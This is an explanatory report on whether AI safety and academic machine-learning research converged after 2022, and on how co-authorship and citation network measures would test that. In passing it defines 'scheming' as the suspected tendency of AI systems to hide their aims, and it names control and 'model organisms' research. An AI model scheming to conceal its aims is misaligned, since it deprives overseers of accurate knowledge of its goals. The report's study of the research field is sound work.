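# Did AI safety and academic machine learning research merge after 2022? The evidence from co-authorship and citations

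## Which communities are meant, and what would count as a merger?

AI safety research is work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence, especially from future systems more capable than people. Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds AI systems by fitting them to data. The subjects are close, but for years the two fields had different researchers, employers and publication venues. Since 2022, safety papers have become much more common at the main machine learning conferences. This could mean that safety researchers and academics started working together, that both groups grew but stayed separate, or that academics gave their existing work a new name.

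Co-authorship and citation records offer one way to test whether the two communities merged. A co-authorship network is a graph in which a line joins any two researchers who have written a paper together. In a citation network, an arrow runs from each paper to every work it cites. If two communities merge, more of these lines and arrows should cross the boundary between them. Counting the crossings requires first defining that boundary, and researchers disagree about where it is.

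### The safety community

The safety community consists of researchers who work on preventing harm from advanced AI and see themselves as part of the AI safety or alignment field. (Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend.) This definition is narrower than the plain meaning of "AI safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that any project aimed at reducing harm from AI ought to count, including work on bias and privacy, but also shows that safety researchers often use the term only for catastrophic risks. The choice of definition affects any count, and *How we define AI safety tools*, the methods page of ETO, a project that measures AI research, acknowledges that there is no objective definition and that all such measurements are therefore imprecise.

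The AI safety community began outside computer science departments. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a December 2025 article by the journalist Celia Ford, traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and wrote at length about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity. A few established academics also took up the subject, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. Most of their colleagues regarded it as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal.

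Many safety researchers work at AI companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, or at non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Much of the non-profits' money comes from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The best known of these donors, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), has given more than $205 million to work on "transformative AI" since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, as Ford discloses. Newcomers often enter the field through MATS, a programme that pairs them with experienced mentors.

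Much of the community's writing appears on LessWrong, a web forum, and on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. LessWrong's moderators check every newcomer's first contribution by hand, according to *From paperclips to bombs*, and readers rank later contributions by voting. To post on the Alignment Forum, a writer must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment full time, even as a professor, is not enough.

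In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues treat the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examine its forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In their abstract, which Princeton CITP published with a talk by Ahmed, they place its members throughout the technology industry, academia and policy organisations, so a person's employer is a poor guide to whether they belong. Funding is also a poor guide. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors took grants from the FTX Future Fund, a large donor to safety work in 2022, to free themselves from teaching, and thought of it as just another grant.

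*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, found the field more divided on important questions than an outsider might expect. "Community" here therefore refers to ties and self-description and doesn't imply a common doctrine.

### The three academic fields

The other community is academic machine learning, which is university-centred research that goes through peer review. The fields that matter most here include natural language processing (NLP) and reinforcement learning (RL). NLP researchers build and study systems that handle human language, and their main conferences are those of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). RL trains a system by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good behaviour. RL researchers publish largely at the general machine learning conferences, the largest of which are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

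Interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a trained model, is spread across several fields. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) date its beginnings within NLP to about 2016. A dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, followed in 2018, and ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference in 2020. The mechanistic interpretability community developed separately, and many of its members came to the subject out of concern about existential risk. Until mid-2023 it shared most of its results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and many NLP researchers did not know it existed.

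Like safety researchers, academics routinely post their work online, as preprints, which are papers that have not yet passed peer review. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 66% of computer science preprints later appear in a peer-reviewed venue. Unlike most Alignment Forum posts, a preprint from an NLP group is usually intended for a conference.

The two sides also differ in what they try to prove. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), mainstream researchers demonstrate what a system can do and report its average performance, whereas alignment researchers must show that a system will not do certain things even in the worst case. A score of 99.9% would be an excellent result for mainstream researchers, but alignment researchers would focus on the remaining 0.1%.

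Many researchers could be counted in either community. The laboratory behind *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) has "safe" and "aligned" in its name, belongs to the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and is funded by both the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy. Its members' papers with other professors count as evidence of a merger if an analyst assigns the members to the safety community, but as ordinary academic collaboration if the analyst assigns them to academia. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people who described themselves as working on AI safety or ethics and found that 70.9% worked in academia. The sample came mostly from one conference and includes ethics researchers, so the figure can't be generalized to the safety community as a whole, but it is high enough to rule out defining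 the communities by workplace.

### Why 2022?

Before language models became dominant, the communities had no common object of study. As late as 2020, "machine learning" mostly meant image recognition. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that over three times as many papers at ICML that year referred to the leading computer vision conference as to any ACL conference. After OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers from many areas moved to language models. The founders of mechanistic interpretability turned from vision to language in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

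OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and the model is then trained towards the kind they prefer. The method had roots in safety research and soon became standard. All the leading laboratories use it, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). As a rough measure of the change, *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data-based history of the field, reports 25 preprints on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025.

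The choice of 2022 as the dividing line is a convention, because the change was gradual. Krueger writes in the memoir *Diary of a Doomer* that academic interest in practical alignment work surged from 2020, mainly because alignment methods were useful for language models, and much less out of curiosity or fear of extinction. Serious worry among professors followed in 2021 and especially 2022. The number of safety papers rose later still: *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 count of accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, found 48 in 2022, 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024. A study whose data stop in 2023 therefore misses most of this growth.

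From around 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what their staff could publish as they turned their research into products, according to Transformer. Some contact between company researchers and academics may therefore not have led to a published paper.

### What insularity costs and what it buys

People care whether a merger happened because they disagree about whether it would be a good thing. In her article, Ford mainly argues against separateness. She says that in a field where funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, people may mistake groupthink for truth, and ideas miss the scrutiny that outsiders would give them. She quotes a group of critics who looked at research on "scheming" (the suspected tendency of AI systems to hide their aims) and complained that a small set of overlapping authors writes most of the papers.

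The other complaint, from NLP researchers, is that newcomers to interpretability have reinvented existing tools. Transformer takes this charge from Saphra and Wiegreffe, who collected it from social media posts, so the two sources report the same testimony. Some of it comes from people whose own field went uncited. Navaie offers something closer to a measurement. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. But the sample is very small, only one person coded it, and there is no matching sample of ordinary machine learning papers to show whether alignment research does worse than neighbouring fields.

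Defenders of the present arrangement talk mostly about time. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and Hobbhahn thinks frontier AI changes as much in that time as other fields do in three years. Writing for reviewers looks like a poor use of time to someone who expects human-level AI within two years. Working with trusted people saves time too, and Alex Altair, an independent researcher, found it far easier to take on people the team already knew than to vet strangers. Peer review in computer science is not worth much anyway, because overworked reviewers now hand papers to ChatGPT. Some in the alignment community also stayed out of journals because publication might help others build dangerous systems.

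The evidence for these benefits is as anecdotal as the evidence for the drawbacks. Publishing on forums is faster, but no one in this dispute has compared the error rates of forum posts and conference papers, so we can't say whether the speed was worth it.

### Four things that "convergence" can mean

People who say that the communities have converged may have any of four things in mind, and each can happen without the rest.

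Convergence is social when people from both communities write papers together. If a researcher at a safety organisation mentors a doctoral student from an NLP department and they post their results on the Alignment Forum, the co-authorship network gains a link between the two communities. But the student's colleagues may never cite the post, take up its subject or publish on the forum themselves.

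A merger is intellectual when papers from one community cite papers from the other. A robotics group might cite the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, a founding work of RLHF, because it wants to use the algorithm to train a walking robot. The group can do this without knowing anyone in AI safety, caring about alignment or publishing outside its usual conferences.

Topical convergence means that both communities study the same things. For example, the mechanistic interpretability researchers who moved to language models took up goals that NLP researchers already had, at first without engaging with those researchers.

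Finally, institutional convergence means publishing in the same venues. ICLR and ICML together accepted 11,979 papers in 2026. Two groups could publish in proceedings of that size for years without sharing any authors, references or research problems.

Co-authorship and citation are better evidence of a merger than shared topics and venues, because both record some contact between the communities, while topics and venues can overlap without any. Co-authorship is the stricter test, since a citation takes only a line to write and may be made out of courtesy or to criticize. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses co-authorship rather than citation on the ground that it shows collaboration most directly.

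### Three accounts of the same increase

If the communities merged, papers with authors from both should make up a growing share of all safety papers, and a larger share than the sizes of the two groups would produce by chance. Citations should also rise in both directions, with academics citing work from the safety community and safety researchers citing the academic work that preceded theirs. If citations rose in only one direction, it would look more like one community borrowing from the other.

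A more sceptical account is that academics relabelled their existing work. The vocabulary has certainly changed. Krueger recalls in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that "alignment" began as a name for the hard technical core of preventing an AI catastrophe. In *Alignment and Safety, part one*, Krueger quotes a researcher who now does "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. "AI safety" had already broadened around 2015 to include such things as self-driving cars that do not crash. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed work, finds clusters on safe reinforcement learning (RL) and robust classification, and treats that work as a whole as an extension of ordinary engineering safety. A list of twenty RL topics in *ARAC* (2026) has separate entries for the alignment and safety of language models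 and for "safe, constrained, and robust" RL. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* raises a commercial version of the suspicion, describing much alignment work as the old problem of building a product that people will pay for.

If relabelling explains the increase, titles and abstracts should change while the co-authorship and citation networks stay largely the same. The new "safety" papers would come from researchers who had published on similar problems before, and would have much the same co-authors and reference lists as their earlier work. Papers that join the two communities would remain rare.

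On the third account, both groups grew side by side. The raw number of joint papers can mislead in this case. If a field grows from 100 papers to 1,000 and its joint papers grow from 5 to 50, the number of joint papers has risen tenfold, but their share is still 5% and the groups have not merged. Citations would likewise multiply mostly within each group. Side-by-side growth and relabelling predict nearly the same links between the groups, so they are hard to distinguish using network data alone. The authors' earlier publications are also needed, to see whether the academics are new to the subject or have only changed its name.

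In the conference count, a language model classified 55,794 accepted papers from 2019 to 2026 by title and abstract, and safety's share rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. A search of the safety papers for ties to a list of safety organisations and funders found them in 5 of 9 papers in 2019 and in 150 of 954, or about 16%, in 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from authors with no visible connection to the organised safety community. This counts against the idea that safety researchers simply moved into the conferences and brought their papers with them. It is weaker evidence against a merger in the full sense, because the search missed an estimated tenth of affiliations and could not detect informal ties.

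The papers' topics give some support to the idea that existing work was relabelled as safety research. Interpretability and adversarial robustness (the defence of models against deliberately misleading inputs), which academics had studied for years, account for 955 of the 2,328 safety papers. Topics that developed within the safety community are rare. The count includes 9 papers on control, which is about limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do, and 5 on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them. But a classifier that reads only titles and abstracts cannot distinguish a new project from an old one described in new terms. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* also contains no citation data, and leaves for future work a check of whether papers from safety organisations cite the independent ones.

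## How do co-authorship and citation networks measure convergence?

To find out whether two research communities have converged, an analyst first chooses a corpus, the set of papers to examine, and labels each paper or author as belonging to one community or the other. The analyst then links papers or authors by joint authorship or citation, decides how much each link should count, and calculates how much the links stay within each community. The result means little by itself, so the analyst compares it with a null model, a randomised version of the network that shows what chance alone would produce. To study change, the analyst repeats the procedure for every year. Each step involves choices, some of which can alter the result by more than the effect the analyst is looking for.

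### Choosing and labelling the papers

An incomplete corpus can make a community look more fragmented than it is. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman built co-authorship networks from four databases of papers from 1995 to 1999. In physics and biomedicine, about 85% or more of authors belonged to the giant component, the largest group of people connected through chains of co-authors. In computer science, only 57% did. Newman suspected that this low figure reflected the database, which took preprints from only about 160 institutions. A corpus of conference papers that leaves out the Alignment Forum could make the safety community look fragmented for the same reason.

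Shared names cause errors in the other direction. Newman's program identified people by surname and initials, and it credited one T. Suzuki, probably several people, with 1,697 biomedical papers in five years, or about one a day. If a program treats a safety researcher and an NLP professor with the same name as one person, it creates a false link between the communities.

An author's label can come from their employer, their membership of a forum or the words in their papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* scores each paper by the share of its matching keywords that come from a list of safety terms rather than ethics terms, and scores authors by adding up their papers. But co-authors then get part of their labels from the same text, so they will tend to look alike even if they chose each other at random. Labels based on each author's earlier publications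 would avoid this.

The measured amount of collaboration between the fields also depends on when researchers are labeled. Suppose an NLP professor starts writing with safety researchers in 2023. If the analyst labels people by their work before 2022, each of these papers links the two communities. If the analyst updates the labels every year, the professor is soon labeled a safety author, and later papers count as collaboration within the safety community. Updated labels can therefore hide a merger that happens because people move from one field to the other.

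### Weighting long author lists

The usual co-authorship network has a link between every two authors of a paper. A paper with n authors produces n(n − 1)/2 links, so two authors make one link, six make 15, and 1,000 make 499,500. Newman doubted that all the authors of a paper with 1,000 names would know one another, and proposed giving each link a weight:

w(i, j) = Σ 1/(n − 1)

The sum runs over all the papers that authors i and j wrote together, and n is the number of authors on each. If two people have written three papers together, with four, two and three authors, their link has a weight of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 11/6. The idea is that a scientist divides a fixed amount of attention among the co-authors of each paper, so an author's weights add up to the number of papers they wrote with others. *The relationship between acquaintanceship and coauthorship in scientific collaboration networks*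 (2011) gives small and repeated collaborations more weight for similar reasons, but treats the relationship between co-authorship and closeness as an assumption.

Newman's weighting counts each co-author link on a paper with n authors as 1/(n − 1). Some analysts use 1/√(n − 1) and call it by the same name, but the difference is large for long author lists. On a paper with 101 authors, each author has links to 100 co-authors. Under Newman's formula each link counts as 1/100, so the author's total is 1. With the square root each link counts as 1/10, and the total is 10.

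Suppose 100 safety researchers each write one paper with one academic, and a company publishes a single report by 101 safety researchers. The table compares four ways of weighting these 101 papers and shows how much the choice can matter.

| Weight of each link | Total for each author of the report | Total for the whole report | Share of all weight that crosses between communities |
|---|---|---|---|
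| 1 (no weighting) | 100 | 5,050 | 1.9% |
| 1/√(n − 1) | 10 | 505 | 16.5% |
| 1/(n − 1), Newman's weight | 1 | 50.5 | 66.4% |
| 2/(n(n − 1)), every paper equal | 0.02 | 1 | 99.0% |

Depending on the weighting, an analyst could conclude from the same papers that the communities almost never work together or that they almost always do. Newman's weight is a sensible choice for questions about people because it gives equal credit for each person's part in each paper. The weighting in the last row is better for questions about papers. Either is easier to defend than no weighting, which lets one paper with a long author list outweigh thousands of small collaborations.

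### Homophily and group size

Homophily, in its simplest form, is the share of links that join members of the same group:

H = links within groups / all links

Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, warn that the value of H in a random network depends heavily on group sizes, which makes it unreliable for comparing different networks. Each link in a network has two ends. Suppose that 10% of these ends belong to safety authors and 90% to other researchers. If the ends pair up at random, both belong to safety authors in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of links, and both belong to others in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Random pairing therefore puts 82% of links within groups, so a homophily of 82% in this network shows no separation. The 83.1% that *Mind the Gap* reports for safety and ethics authors likewise needs to be compared with the value expected by chance in its network.

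Now let the safety community grow until it holds 30% of the link-ends. Random pairing puts 9% + 49% = 58% of links within groups, and the share that crosses between them rises from 18% to 42%. Cross-group collaboration has more than doubled, but people still choose their co-authors as indifferently as before. To remove the effect of growth, the analyst can divide the observed cross-group share by the share that random mixing would give. If p is the safety community's share of link-ends, this ratio is

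R = observed cross-group share / 2p(1 − p)

In the example, R is 18/18 = 1 before the growth and 42/42 = 1 after it. A value below 1 means that the groups collaborate less than expected by chance. If only 90 of the original 1,000 links had crossed between groups, instead of 180, homophily would have been 91% and R would have been 0.5. The Normalized Collaboration Index is a similarly corrected measure of joint work between universities and companies.

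The E-I index is another common measure. *Krackhardt’s EI Score* gives its formula, which comes from a 1988 paper by Krackhardt and Stern:

E-I = (external links − internal links) / (external links + internal links)

The E-I index compares external links, which run between groups, with internal links, which run within them. It is −1 if every link is internal and +1 if every link is external. A value of 0 means the two kinds are equal in number, which Saxena and colleagues point out is not the same as random mixing. Random mixing gives −0.64 when safety authors hold 10% of the link-ends and −0.16 when they hold 30%. At 10%, the index cannot reach 0, because in a network of 1,000 links that would take 500 cross-group links and safety authors have only 200 link-ends. Niezink (2025), in *The E-I index uncovered*, argues that researchers often misinterpret significance tests of the index and that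 the choice of reference value affects the conclusion. R Documentation's *EI {egor}* describes one correction, which replaces the link counts with densities, meaning the share of possible links that exist.

### Assortativity and its limits

Assortativity builds the correction for chance into the measure. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines it as

r = (Σ eᵢᵢ − Σ aᵢbᵢ) / (1 − Σ aᵢbᵢ)

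Here eᵢᵢ is the share of all links that run within group i, aᵢ is the share that start in group i, and bᵢ is the share that end there. Co-authorship links have no direction, so aᵢ and bᵢ are equal. The first sum is then the homophily, and the second is the homophily expected from random mixing. With 91% homophily in the 10/90 network, r = (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. When there are only two groups and links have no direction, r = 1 − R, so assortativity and the ratio contain the same information. For scale, Newman found an assortativity of 0.621 by race among heterosexual partners in San Francisco in 1992, and 0.586 for American college football games, where teams mostly play others in their own regional conference.

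Random mixing always gives r = 0 and complete separation always gives r = 1, but other values are harder to compare. If every safety author wrote only with outsiders, r would be −0.11 in the 10/90 network and −0.43 in the 30/70 network. *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks* (2022) shows a more serious problem with the coefficient, which can change with group sizes even when the tendency to mix stays the same.

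AI safety's rapid growth can make the communities seem to move apart even if researchers' preferences for co-authors stay the same. Suppose that two researchers from different communities are always half as likely to write together as two from the same community. If safety researchers grow from 10% to 30% of the network, r rises from 0.13 to 0.29. The ratio R falls from 0.87 to 0.71 for the same reason. R stays at 1 under random mixing, but when the communities are partly separate, it changes with their relative sizes.

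A more stable measure compares the chance of a link between two members of the same group with the chance of a link between members of different groups. In the example, the first chance is twice the second at both sizes. Saxena and colleagues list an odds ratio of this kind and note that it does not depend on group sizes, but that people without links can distort it. Another proposed fix rescales assortativity by group sizes, but *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (2024) proves that the rescaled version loses other properties that a good measure should have. Since every measure has some defect, a study of growing communities should publish the counts of links and authors in each group so that others can calculate the alternatives.

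A single coefficient is also an average over the whole network. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) shows five networks, each with 40 nodes and 160 links, that all have an assortativity of 0 but differ in how their nodes mix locally. Two communities could likewise have a moderate average because everyone collaborates a little across the boundary, or because one interpretability group does so constantly and the rest never do.

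There is a further complication when papers have more than two authors. Laber and Klein (2026), in *A Guide to Higher-Order Homophily*, point out that the division into links within and between groups then breaks down, since a paper by four safety researchers and one academic is partly both. They recommend measures that keep each paper whole and count how many of its authors come from each group. The chance value changes as well. If authors join papers at random, the share of n-author papers that include both groups is

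1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of authors are safety researchers and co-authors are chosen at random, 18% of two-author papers will have authors from both communities, compared with 41% of five-author papers and 65% of ten-author papers. So if author lists lengthen, mixed papers will become more common even if people's preferences for co-authors stay the same. A study that counts mixed papers has to compare papers with equal numbers of authors.

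### Distance and bridge authors

Homophily describes direct collaboration. Other measures ask how easily someone in one community could reach someone in the other through a chain of acquaintances. The shortest path between two researchers, d(s, t), is the smallest number of co-authorship links that joins them. Two people who have written together are one step apart, and two people with a common co-author are two steps apart. Reachability within k steps is the share of cross-community pairs that are close enough:

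reachability = pairs with d(s, t) ≤ k / all pairs of one safety author and one other author

A low figure does not by itself show separation. *Collaboration in computer science* (2010) found that 31% of all shortest paths had exactly six steps, so many pairs of computer scientists were more than five steps apart, the limit for which *Mind the Gap* reports its results. It is more useful to compare the figure with the one for pairs inside each community, or with a null model.

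A few papers can also change distances a great deal. Suppose a safety researcher and an NLP professor each have 20 other co-authors, and no chain of co-authorship connects the two groups. One joint paper puts all 400 pairs across the two groups within three steps of each other. Homophily barely changes, since the paper adds only one cross-community link. A large rise in reachability may therefore come from a few friendships.

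Weighted distances partly account for the strength of each connection. Newman sets the length of a link to 1 divided by its weight, so frequent collaborators are close together. *Collaboration in computer science* compared weighted and unweighted shortest paths for 10,000 random pairs of authors and found that the path with the fewest people often ran through weak ties. Someone looking for an introduction might do better with a longer chain of people who know one another well.

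A bridge author is someone through whom many of these paths run. The standard measure is betweenness, which for two communities is

B(v) = Σ σ(s, t, v) / σ(s, t)

where σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths between safety author s and other author t, and σ(s, t, v) is the number of those that pass through author v. If two equally short paths join a pair and only one runs through v, the pair adds 1/2 to the total.

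Studies often find that most paths between two groups of researchers run through a few bridge authors. This concentration is evidence of a divide only if it is greater than in a comparable network without one, because paths are concentrated within ordinary fields too. In Newman's physics network, 64% of an average scientist's shortest paths to everyone else ran through a single co-author, and another 17% ran through a second.

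### Counting citations in both directions

In a citation network each link has a direction, so there are two rates to measure. The cross-citation rate from safety to academia is

C(safety → academia) = citations from safety papers to academic papers / all citations from safety papers

The rate from academia to safety is the same fraction with the two communities swapped. Both rates usually leave out references to works outside both communities.

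Suppose again that safety papers are 10% of the literature and make 10% of the citations. If authors cited at random, 90% of the citations in safety papers would go to academic work, and 10% of those in academic papers would go to safety work. Now suppose the real rates are 60% and 1%. Safety researchers then cite academics at two thirds of the chance rate, and academics cite safety researchers at one tenth of it. One community would be borrowing from another that mostly ignores it. Newman's assortativity formula gives r = 0.50 for these citations, the same value as in the co-authorship example, where collaboration was mutual by definition, so r doesn't show that the borrowing is one-sided. *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks* makes the same objection to single-valued measures, which can even equal zero when the mixing is strongly lopsided.

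This report defines the chance rate as each community's share of the papers that an author could have cited, while Newman's formula uses each community's share of the citations that papers receive. If academics ignore safety papers, those papers receive few citations, so the expected rate under Newman's formula falls and the neglect looks milder. With the numbers above, academic papers cite safety work at 10% of the expected rate by the first definition and 20% by the second.

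Papers can also be related without citing each other. Write A(k, i) = 1 if paper k cites paper i, and 0 if it does not. Then two further measures are

co-citation(i, j) = Σ A(k, i) × A(k, j)

bibliographic coupling(i, j) = Σ A(i, k) × A(j, k)

The co-citation count of two papers is the number of later papers that cite both. Their bibliographic coupling is the number of earlier works that both cite. Long reference lists overlap more easily, so analysts often divide the coupling count by the square root of the product of the two lists' lengths. Two papers with 40 and 90 references, 12 of them shared, have a normalized coupling of 12/√3,600 = 0.2.

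Coupling can be measured as soon as a paper appears, so it suits recent years better than co-citation, which can take years to build up. Neither measure requires contact between the communities. An NLP paper and a safety paper on the inner workings of language models may cite the same standard works on model design even if their authors have never heard of one another. A rise in coupling is therefore good evidence that the topics have converged, but only weak evidence that the communities have merged.

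According to ETO's *Documentation*, its Map of Science groups publications into nearly 92,000 clusters by their citation links and the similarity of their texts. It counts a cluster as AI safety if at least 10% of its articles from the past five years are about the subject. The map does not record how clusters branched or merged, and its data for the last year or two are incomplete, so it can show which safety and academic papers are closely related now but not whether they have become more closely related over time.

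### Two null models and what they rule out

The formula 2p(1 − p) gives an expected value but does not show how far a real network could differ from it by chance, and many of the other measures have no simple formula. Analysts therefore generate hundreds or thousands of random networks, compute the measure in each, and count how often the random value is at least as extreme as the real one.

One method is to randomly reassign the labels "safety" and "other", keeping every link and the number of each label unchanged. If hardly any of the shuffled networks are as segregated as the real one, the sizes of the two groups do not explain the segregation.

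The other is to rewire links. *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* (2026) describes the basic step, in which a computer picks two links, say u–v and x–y, and replaces them with u–y and x–v. Everyone keeps the same number of links, and after many swaps the choice of partners is random. If the real network is still more segregated than the rewired ones, the number of links each person has does not explain the result either.

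The two methods can disagree. Suppose safety researchers are 20% of the people but hold only 10% of the link-ends, because they have fewer co-authors. Shuffling labels gives an expected cross-group share of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, while rewiring gives 18%, as before. If the real share is 18%, label shuffling indicates strong separation and rewiring indicates none. Rewiring is the better test here, because the shortage of cross-group links comes entirely from safety researchers having fewer co-authors of any kind.

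Rewiring has a weakness too, because swapping single links treats every paper as if it had two authors. *Configuration Models of Random Hypergraphs* (Chodrow, 2019) tests how this affects clustering, the tendency of a person's co-authors to write with each other as well. A network of geologists had a clustering of 0.8200. Random networks made by swapping links had only 0.00035, which would suggest that geologists form extraordinarily tight circles. But random networks that kept the number of authors on each paper had 0.8196, so nearly all of the clustering is a by-product of papers with several authors.

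Tests of separation face a similar problem. A paper by 20 members of one safety laboratory produces 190 links within the safety community, and a null model that swaps links treats them as 190 separate choices. The random networks then vary too little, so a modest difference looks highly significant. A fairer test swaps authors between papers while keeping the number of authors per paper and papers per author fixed.

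Label shuffling also needs care. *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* (2026) finds that the validity of such tests depends on whether the shuffled data reproduce the dependence in the original data. Members of a laboratory usually share both a label and a set of co-authors. If the analyst shuffles labels individually, almost any real network will look segregated by comparison. Shuffling the labels of whole laboratories would be a stricter test.

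Whether analysts count repeated contacts can change a study's conclusion. In *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences*, Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues (2016) used encounters among 17 barn swallows to test whether birds of similar colour tended to associate. They found evidence of this when they recorded only whether two birds had ever met (p = 0.001), but not when they counted every meeting (p = 0.852). Analysts of co-authorship face the same choice when researchers write one paper across the boundary and ten within their own community. Fosdick and colleagues also found that the average assortativity of random networks was not always zero, so even a measure that corrects for chance needs a null model.

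Well-chosen null models can partly explain a gap. Zappalà, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Gender disparities in the dissemination and acquisition of scientific knowledge*, simulated how news would spread among co-authors in physics, and found that it reached women more slowly than their numbers predicted. They then reassigned genders at random in several ways. When they preserved only the changing share of women, the disadvantage disappeared. When they also preserved the difference between men's and women's numbers of co-authors, most of it returned. The disadvantage therefore came largely from women having fewer co-authors, not from their smaller share of the field. A comparable study of AI safety could hold each author's employer, city or number of papers fixed in turn. Without these controls, a significant result would show that the communities are separate, but not whether this is because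 researchers prefer like-minded colleagues or because they mostly write with people in the same building.

### Repeating the measurement by year

Convergence is a change, so a single figure for a whole period can't show it. Zappalà and colleagues used a separate network for each year from 1970 to 2020. Over that period, women rose from 2.4% to 15.3% of the physicists whose gender they could infer. *Collaboration in sensor network research* (2009) is closer to what a study of AI safety would need, because it calculated assortativity by institution, department, position and country for each year from 2001 to 2007.

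Pooling the years hides the trend and can also create apparent separation where there was none. Suppose that the 10/90 network and the 30/70 network come from successive years, each with 1,000 links and perfectly random mixing. Together they have 180 + 420 = 600 cross-group links out of 2,000, or 30%. Safety authors hold 20% of the pooled link-ends, for which the expected cross-group share is 32%. The ratio R therefore falls to 0.94, suggesting a slight aversion that existed in neither year. This happens because people in the first year could not write with colleagues who arrived in the second. The faster a community grows, the larger this error can become.

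Newman used five years of papers, a window short enough for the network to stay roughly the same throughout. That is too long for studying a change around 2022, since a window from 2020 to 2024 would include years before and after the change. Yearly networks are small, so a single large project can move the result. Overlapping windows of two or three years are a reasonable compromise. The rules for choosing papers and labelling authors must also stay the same from year to year, or a change in the rules may look like a change in researchers' behaviour.

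### Co-authorship or citations?

*Mind the Gap* prefers co-authorship partly because citation data are noisy. Co-authorship data are less noisy, and Newman thought it fair to assume that most pairs of co-authors know each other, except on very large projects. Co-authorship is the natural measure of whether safety researchers and academics now work together.

The direction of citations is an advantage for studying a merger, although *Mind the Gap* also counts it as a difficulty. Citations can show whether academics have begun to use the safety community's ideas while safety researchers still ignore theirs, or the reverse. Co-authorship cannot show this because it is always mutual. Citations can also register influence between people who never meet, which *Mind the Gap* concedes its own method misses. And since most papers have many more references than authors, citations provide more data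 for each year.

The analyst should count the references that each year's papers make, not the citations they receive. A paper from 2025 has had less time to attract citations than one from 2021, so a count of citations received would show cross-citation falling in the latest years regardless of the real trend. Reference lists do not have this problem because they are complete when the paper comes out.

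## How separate were the communities before 2022?

Before 2022, the two communities worked on overlapping subjects. Much of the safety community's theoretical work appeared on its own forum, while its applied work appeared on the same preprint server that academics used. Several groups counted and sorted safety papers between 2020 and 2022, but none measured how often the two communities wrote papers together. The baseline for judging later change is therefore rough and rests mainly on where people published and what they wrote about.

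### A forum and a preprint server

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) compared posts on the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, with alignment papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. It covered 2,138 forum posts, collected in March 2022, and 707 arXiv papers. Output on the two platforms had grown from fewer than 20 articles a year to more than 400 in about five years, so the community was already changing quickly by 2022.

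To sort the articles by subject, Kirchner and colleagues used a language model that turns a title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Related papers get similar lists. An algorithm then divided the articles into five clusters. The researchers chose the number five, and they admit that this choice was partly subjective. They named each cluster based on its most frequent authors and words.

| Cluster | Articles | Mostly published on | Most frequent authors (articles) |
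|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Alignment Forum | S. Armstrong (154), S. Garrabrant (95), A. Demski (94) |
| Value alignment | 670 | Alignment Forum | S. Armstrong (54), S. Byrnes (32), P. Christiano (29) |
| Tool alignment | 593 | arXiv | J. Steinhardt (20), D. Hendrycks (17), E. Hubinger (14) |
| Agent alignment | 567 | arXiv | S. Levine (55), P. Abbeel (34), A. Dragan (29) |
| AI governance | 383 | Alignment Forum | D. Kokotajlo (21), A. Dafoe (19), G. Worley III (11) |

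The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, although the two sources together held 2,845 articles, so they are best read as rough proportions.

"Alignment foundations", the oldest part of the field, is the attempt to work out its basic concepts. "Tool alignment" deals with systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models, and "agent alignment" deals with systems that act in an environment, usually after training by RL. Theory appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. An NLP or RL researcher who followed new preprints could have come across the applied work but would have missed most of the theory.

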